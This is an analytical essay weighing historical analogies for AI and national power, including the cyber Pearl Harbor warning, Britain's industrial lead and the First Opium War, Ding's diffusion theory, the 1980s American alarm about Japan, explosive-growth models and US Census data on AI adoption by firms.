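The warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" is the closest of these comparisons to the multi-sector claim. The security writer Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991. Leon Panetta, then US Secretary of Defense, gave the best-known version in October 2012, though he did not mention AI. He said attackers could derail trains, contaminate water supplies and shut down the power grid. In his worst case, they would attack several kinds of critical infrastructure at once, in combination with a physical attack on the United States.

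No publicly known attack of this kind has happened in the 35 years since Schwartau's warning, and sceptics reasonably ask why adding AI should make the same prediction more believable. This record is strong evidence against a high yearly risk but only weak evidence against a low one. If the chance of such an attack had been 2 percent each year, there would have been a 49 percent chance of getting through 35 years without one. At 5 percent a year, that chance would have been 17 percent, and at 10 percent a year, it would have been 2.5 percent.

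The calculation treats all 35 years alike, but conditions changed over that period. Countries depend on computers much more than they did in 1991, and attackers have only recently had AI that can complete long intrusions. On the other hand, several states have had the means to cause serious damage for years and have held back, perhaps because they feared retaliation, a fear that AI would not remove.

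The attack on Pearl Harbor is a poor example of a decisive blow. On 7 December 1941 Japan killed about 2,400 Americans and sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbour. But the aircraft carriers were at sea, and Japanese pilots left the repair yards and fuel tanks largely intact. The US Navy returned six of the eight battleships to service. Surprise gave Japan about six months of rapid gains, but it lost the war. The outcome depended on recovery, because the United States could repair or replace its ships faster than Japan could build its own.

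Japan attacked the United States from a position of weakness, a few months after the United States had stopped selling it oil. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites Japan as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and suggests that Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected to lose the race to AGI decisively. US controls on chip exports to China are much less drastic than the oil embargo, because a shortage of advanced chips does not bring an economy or a navy to a halt. Still, Japan's case suggests that the state most likely to attempt a surprise attack may be the one that is falling behind.

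### How to choose the cases

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan took a more systematic approach in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 study for Harvard's Belfer Center. They assessed nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology by the same criteria, including how destructive and costly each was, how far its civilian and military uses overlapped, and how hard it was to monitor. They judged that AI has great destructive potential, may become cheap, and is hard to monitor or keep out of civilian hands.

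Asking the same questions about each case keeps an author from noticing only the resemblances that support the argument. But Allen and Chan chose technologies that everyone already knew to be important. Governments can learn from these cases how to manage a transformative technology, but not how often a promising one disappoints.

The papers collected by Kreps and colleagues use history mostly to support arguments about how states behave. Fearon relies least on historical analogy. He starts with a mechanism, nuclear retaliation, and asks what AI would have to do to remove it. This kind of argument is harder to distort by choosing examples selectively, but it depends on identifying the right mechanism. Fearon's argument concerns invasion and coercion, so it is much less relevant to whether an attacker could shut down a power grid.

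Another safeguard is to write down expectations before looking at the evidence. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo predicted what he would conclude about the conquests and said how confident he was in each prediction. He ranked steel armour first among the technologies, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, and gave this ranking a 20 percent chance of being correct. Readers can compare these predictions with his later conclusions to see where the evidence surprised him.

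A fairer sample would include cases regardless of outcome, such as every state that was first to use a major new weapon. It would include cases that both sides tend to leave out, such as Germany's V-2. In 1944 Germany was the only country with long-range ballistic missiles, which were among the "Wunderwaffen", or wonder weapons, that Nazi propaganda had promised. It fired more than 3,000 V-2s, mostly at London and Antwerp, but surrendered eight months after the first launches. The Modern War Institute advises American officials to avoid sweeping claims about AI wonder weapons, because such claims could intensify nuclear competition.

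The same rule would also include leads that lasted. The United States had stealth aircraft in service from 1983 and used them on the first night of the Gulf War. China did not have a stealth fighter in service until 2017, 34 years after the first American stealth aircraft entered service. Stealth aircraft require specialised materials, precise manufacturing and long experience, so a rival could not catch up by copying a file. If China gained a lead in AI that rested on factories and military skill, that lead might last far longer than one that rested on a model.

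Only two of these cases, the bombing of Iraq and the atomic attack that Harmon's committee studied, involved power, transport, industry and communications together. *Dreadnought* changed naval warfare, stealth aircraft changed air warfare, and the missile gap concerned a single class of weapon. In the two broader cases, the attacker relied on bombs and an open war rather than covert access to computers.

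## Comparisons with industrial and economic history

Weapons such as the battleship *Dreadnought* changed how states fought. Industrialisation also changed how they made goods, moved freight and raised money, so it is a closer precedent for disruption across many sectors. But its effects took decades to spread, which makes it a poorer precedent for sudden disruption.

Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, argue that a major innovation can change what national power consists of. Before the Industrial Revolution, a group's military strength could be roughly judged by how many people it could arm. Afterwards, factories and access to raw materials mattered too. States' goals also changed. Conquering land had been the main way to become richer, but a state could now do so by making its own workers more productive. Daniels and Chang expect the transition to AI to take decades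 as well.

Electricity shows why such changes are slow. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners gained little by replacing that engine with an electric motor. They gained more by giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the factory, but this required new buildings, trained engineers and cheap power. The electrical generator dates to 1871, but American industry did not electrify widely until decades later (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). Factories also needed the steam turbine, which was invented about a decade after the generator, according to Ding and Dafoe.

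In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House asks whether AI could bring a second "Great Divergence", the term for the period when industrialising countries began to grow much faster than the rest of the world. The paper treats the effects of AI as uncertain, but it is not a neutral assessment because it also promotes the administration's plans for American dominance.

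### Britain's lead and the First Opium War

Britain is the best historical example of a lead that reached production, finance and war. Its share of world manufacturing rose twelvefold between 1750 and 1880, while China's fell by more than half. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these shares, in percent:

| Country | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
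| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| Japan | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |

The early figures are rough because nobody measured Chinese manufacturing in 1750. Coal output is easier to estimate. According to the Modern History Sourcebook, the United Kingdom mined 34.2 million tonnes a year in the early 1840s, nearly three times as much as France, Germany, Belgium and Austria combined.

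China's industrialisation per person fell in absolute terms as well as relative to Britain's. The economic historian Paul Bairoch, in estimates reprinted by Macmillan, put it at 8 in 1750, 6 in 1830 and 3 in 1900, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100.

The steamship *Nemesis* combined Britain's advantages. It belonged to the East India Company, a commercial firm with shareholders. Its iron hull and steam engine let it attack up shallow rivers, even against the wind, and on 7 January 1841 it destroyed Chinese war junks near Canton. The Victorian Web describes iron and steam as central to British military superiority in the Opium Wars.

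The First Opium War began in 1839, after Chinese officials confiscated and destroyed British merchants' opium. Britain sent about 19,000 troops and 37 ships against some 222,000 Chinese troops. In July 1842 British forces captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangtze, and cut the route that carried grain to Beijing. The Qing government made peace the next month. It gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars.

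The capture of Zhenjiang is the part of the First Opium War that most resembles a disruption of many sectors at once. Food supplies and tax revenue, much of it paid in grain, both depended on the Grand Canal, so blocking it put pressure on the whole government. But Britain needed a fleet and an open war to do this, and China had no way to retaliate against London.

#### How much was due to industry

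Britain defeated China before most of Britain's industrial lead had developed. In 1830, Bairoch's index of industrial output per person stood at 25 for Britain and 6 for China. Since China had roughly 15 times as many people, its total industrial output was probably still more than three times Britain's. Britain's total caught up only around 1860. *Nick Crafts's "Forging Ahead, Falling Behind & Fighting Back"* (Koyama, 2026) reports that steam had barely changed most of the British economy by then, and that its benefits did not spread fully until the second half of the century.

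The history of steam power supports the fear of a hostile state's lead in AI. A few steamships helped Britain win a war long before steam had transformed its industry, so a hostile state might also use AI effectively in cyber operations years before people in its factories and hospitals had learned to use it.

Some of Britain's strengths, however, were older than its industry. MIT Visualizing Cultures describes how two British frigates fought 29 Chinese vessels at Chuanbi on 3 November 1839. Both frigates were sailing ships, so the British victory owed more to naval gunnery and experience than to steam. Britain had founded the Bank of England in 1694, and cheap government borrowing had helped Britain fight wars throughout the eighteenth century.

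China also had problems that Britain did not cause. Chiculture, a Hong Kong website on Chinese history, mentions China's weaker weapons, but also a national decline and growing corruption that began at the end of the Qianlong emperor's reign, in the 1790s. It describes Qing officials as too corrupt and incompetent to defend the country. Commanders in the south sent the emperor false reports of victory, which made it harder for him to know how badly the war was going.

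Japan's later success suggests that these internal weaknesses mattered a great deal. Western warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, but a new government reorganised the state and the armed forces after 1868. Japan then defeated China in the war of 1894 to 1895, although Macmillan's figures imply that China's output was still several times Japan's. Neither economic size nor an early technological shock decided the outcome.

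Britain's lead did not make the war inevitable either. The British government won the House of Commons vote on the war by 271 to 262, the Hoover Institution reports, so five members could have reversed the result by changing sides. In *The first opium war*, Cormack reviews a history by Stephen Platt that emphasises corruption, mistakes and misfortune on the way to war.

Chinese leaders have reason to remember the First Opium War. According to Saylor Academy's *The First Opium War*, conventional textbooks date modern Chinese history from 1842, although the academy warns that focusing only on Western force gives too narrow a picture of the period. A government that remembers the war may be quick to see a large American lead in AI as a threat.

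### Ding's theory of how powers rise

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country pulls ahead of its rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, whether or not it introduced the technology first. He disputes the common explanation that Britain rose because it invented better ways to make cotton and iron before anyone else did.

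In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding said he began studying past industrial revolutions to find lessons for competition in AI. He kept finding evidence against what he calls the "leading sector" theory, in which a country rises by dominating a few new industries. He credits ordinary engineers, and the education systems that train large numbers of them, with much of a country's rise.

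British cotton production surged after the invention of new spinning machines. But according to Wellisz's summary of Ding's argument, textiles accounted for only a small part of the later growth in productivity and income. Mechanisation and the factory system mattered more because many industries adopted them.

Koyama's account of Nick Crafts's work also supports the view that the process was slow. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, was only 0.4 percent a year from 1770 to 1850, or about 38 percent over the 80 years. But growth in that period relied on a few key sectors, and most people still worked in traditional ones, which fits Ding's theory less well. Steam spread widely later, when Britain was already ahead.

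The United States and Germany both challenged Britain in the late nineteenth century, and the United States became the larger industrial power. The leading-sector theory credits American success to chemicals, steel and motor vehicles, but Germany was stronger in the new chemical industry. Ding argues instead that the United States succeeded because its firms spread new production methods more widely, helped by a deep supply of engineers.

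The case is less clear in Bairoch's figures. Between 1880 and 1913, industrialisation per person rose from 38 to 126 in the United States and from 25 to 85 in Germany, slightly more than tripling in both. The United States stayed ahead largely because it started ahead and had more people. But manufacturing is only part of an economy, and better engineers could have raised productivity elsewhere.

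*British Economic Growth and Development* finds that the United States and Germany overtook Britain mostly through services and the movement of workers out of farming, and less through changes in relative manufacturing productivity. This finding weakens both the leading-sector theory and the case for industrial engineers as the main cause.

According to *The decline and fall of Britain* in Works in Progress, American manufacturing workers produced 50 percent more than their British counterparts in 1870 and 100 percent more by the First World War. Electricity cannot explain the 1870 gap, because electric power had not yet reached factories.

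In the 1980s Japan excelled in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, but it did not overtake the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* summarises Ding's explanation: American companies adopted computers faster and more widely, and the United States had more software engineers and computer scientists.

Japan also suffered a collapse in share and land prices after 1989 and a long banking crisis, so slow computerisation cannot explain all of its stagnation. Ding's theory is plausible but far from proven, because it rests on only three main historical cases, each with several possible causes.

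If Ding is right, the gap of a few months between the best American and Chinese models matters much less than how well each country trains people to use them. Wellisz reports Ding's view that neither country can monopolise AI and that both concentrate too much on research. But Ding is writing about which country becomes the leading economic power, and a state could lose that contest and still break into its rival's power grid.

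### The American alarm about Japan

In the 1980s many American officials and experts feared that Japan would become the world's leading economic power by dominating electronics and other advanced industries. Ding and Dafoe describe how government agencies, academics and industry groups published dozens of lists of "critical technologies". In 1990 the Pentagon listed 20 and identified five groups of technologies important to military superiority in which Japanese firms led.

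Some of the evidence for American decline came from poor measurement. In 1986 the Commerce Department reported a $2.6 billion trade deficit in high-tech industries, but its category for office and computing machines included scales and cash registers. When an analyst counted advanced products instead of whole industries, a deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988 became a surplus of $3.5 billion.

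The measures that followed were often too broad. In 1986 the government negotiated limits on machine-tool imports from Japan and other countries, partly to avoid military dependence on foreign suppliers. But many kinds of machine tool were standard products available from several countries. The limits also restricted new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, who were already reducing American dependence on Japan. Ding and Dafoe think the government should have concentrated on a few specialised tools, such as grinders for ceramics, where Japan dominated American imports.

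Meanwhile the Pentagon neglected dependencies and weaknesses at home. In November 1988 Avtex, a clothing-fibre company, announced that it would close. It was the only producer of a rayon fibre that American missiles and rockets needed, and the remaining supply would have run out before a substitute could be found. Officials had to negotiate a deal to keep the company open. The armed forces also used some 400 programming languages and variations, and the Air Force sent no one to a meeting meant to set a common software standard.

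Japan did not overtake the United States. Its economy stagnated in the 1990s, while American firms gained from computers and software. The American supercomputer industry, which Washington had protected more actively than steel, also did well, and by 1993 it held 85 percent of the European public-sector market. The officials who raised the alarm were right that Japanese companies led in some important technologies, but wrong about how that would affect American power.

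#### What the episode can show about China

Analysts who warn about China today can make the same mistakes, for example by counting AI patents or treating every technology with "AI" in its name as critical. It would be more useful to list the products that have only one or two suppliers and estimate how long a replacement would take. The Avtex case shows that such a product may be old and made domestically.

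Japan's failure to catch up is much weaker evidence that China will also fail. Japan had about half the American population, whereas Daniels and Chang expected China's population and total economic output to exceed those of the United States for the foreseeable future. Japan was also an ally that relied on American troops for its defence. In the 1980s, Americans feared losing markets and depending on foreign parts, whereas Chinese hackers have already entered American infrastructure. A banking crisis in the rival country could end the economic threat, but it would not remove hackers from a water company's network.

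Other warnings about an industrial rival have come true. In 1896 the popular book *Made in Germany* warned British readers about German competition. By 1913 Germany produced 17.7 percent of the world's industrial output and Britain 14 percent, according to the Modern History Sourcebook. Germany's success gave it the industry to fight a long war against Britain from 1914, although it did not stop several British sectors at once. Using Japan as the only precedent would hide this possibility.

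### Why AI might not follow the old pattern

AI could spread faster than electricity because companies can reach it through computers they already own. It might also do some of the work that made earlier technologies slow to spread, such as training staff, rewriting software and redesigning production lines. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader could pull ahead while others are still learning to use older models.

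Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) turns this into an economic argument. If AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can invest its output in more AI workers, which produce more output and pay for still more workers. Growth could then keep getting faster. Forethought uses a simple equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. Suppose k is 0.01 and one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1. After 25 years their outputs are 4 and 1.33, so the leader is three times as large instead of twice. After 40 years they are 10 and 1.67, a ratio of six. If both countries had grown exponentially at the same rate, the leader would have stayed twice as large. The gap also widened in RAND's simulations, but there the feedback ran through research, use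 and hardware.

The equation leaves out trade between countries. Forethought points out that countries trading freely would grow as a bloc, so a single leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world combined. It suggests that the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The American share is already a quarter, so it cannot literally rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American to foreign output did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73 percent.

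Britain never came close to such dominance. Its share of world manufacturing peaked at about 23 percent, and Germany and the United States copied and improved on its methods. Britain mined nearly eight times as much coal as Germany in the early 1840s, but only about one and a half times as much by the early 1900s.

Forethought describes its conclusions as tentative and regards the copying of technology as the strongest objection to its argument. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. An American company might sell its AI to a German manufacturer, whose staff would use it to build robots. The robots and much of the know-how would then be in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to forbid profitable sales and risk losing the customers to China.

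A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that copying would become harder if AI systems did the research. Fewer people would know the secrets, and a foreign government could not place a human spy among AI systems in a data centre. On this view, a head start of several years, or perhaps only months, would be enough. The argument applies better to a country's research than to the products it sells, since a buyer can still take a robot apart.

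### Adoption by American firms

The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of businesses about AI every two weeks, which provides early evidence of how fast the technology is spreading.

| Period | Firms using AI | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 3.7% | Use in producing goods or services |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | Use in producing goods or services |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | Use in any business function |
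| December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% | Use in any business function |

The first two figures come from Fortune's *How many companies are using AI, really?* (2024), the third from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) and the last from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The bureau broadened its question in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026), so the rise from 5.4 to 18 percent overstates how much behaviour changed. A bakery that used AI only to write job advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

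*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption under the old question was still growing fast, rising by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. If it kept growing at that rate from 18 percent, it would reach 90 percent in just over three years. Under the new question, firms expected adoption to rise from 18 to 22 percent within six months. If it kept rising by four percentage points every six months, it would reach 90 percent in nine years. Firms' expectations have been fairly accurate before. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and about 9 percent were using it at the end of June.

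Either path would be faster than the spread of electricity through American factories. But the survey counts a firm as an AI user whether it has reorganised its whole business or has one employee who drafts letters with a chatbot. By the same standard, a factory that had electric lights but still ran its machines on steam would have counted as an electricity user.

Adoption also looks higher when larger employers count for more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms using AI employed 32 percent of workers. Allen reports that in a separate survey of individuals, about 41 percent used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them may do so without their managers' knowledge. These figures suggest that trying AI is easy and spreads quickly, while changing how a company works takes longer, as Ding's theory would predict.

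These figures cannot show whether AI will speed up its own development, since a few laboratories could use it to do that while most firms used no AI. They also do not compare the United States with China. In Ding's theory, the advantage goes to the country that spreads a technology more widely, so fast American adoption would be no advantage if Chinese firms adopted AI faster.

### When the slow pattern would break

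| | Slow pattern | Faster pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Work | AI helps people, who need training and still limit output | AI replaces people quickly, including in physical work |
| Reorganisation | Firms have to redesign their own operations | AI does most of the redesign |
| Copying | Companies sell AI abroad and rivals learn from it | The leader keeps its models and products from rivals |
| Research | Each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last | Improvements make the next ones easier to find |

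Evidence from 2026 fits the slow column best for work and reorganisation, since most American firms did not yet use AI in any business function. Copying has also continued between the United States and China. The evidence on research is less settled, and a change there could alter the other rows within a few years.

*Explosive growth from substitution* argues that the Industrial Revolution took off because new technology let people produce more without more land, which had been the main limit on growth. AI could similarly let output grow without more labour. Current data give little indication of how close this is, and the least certain figure is the share of AI production costs that still goes to human workers. If that share fell towards zero while output kept rising, it would be a sign that a country could expand its AI industry without waiting to train more people.

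AI may be hardest to apply to physical work, because robotics has progressed slowly. Governments and armies can also resist change. Daniels and Chang recall that the US Air Force preferred crewed bombers to intercontinental missiles until President Eisenhower pressured it directly. They add that medium-sized powers can sometimes adopt an innovation faster than large ones.

Slow adoption would not remove every danger from a rival's AI. Before the First World War, Churchill had to decide whether to convert British warships from coal, which Britain mined itself, to oil, which it had to import. As Ding and Dafoe explain, oil gave the navy faster, longer-range ships but made it dependent on distant suppliers. A country that adopted a rival's AI over ten years could end up as dependent on it as one that adopted it in two, though it would have more time to arrange a second supplier.
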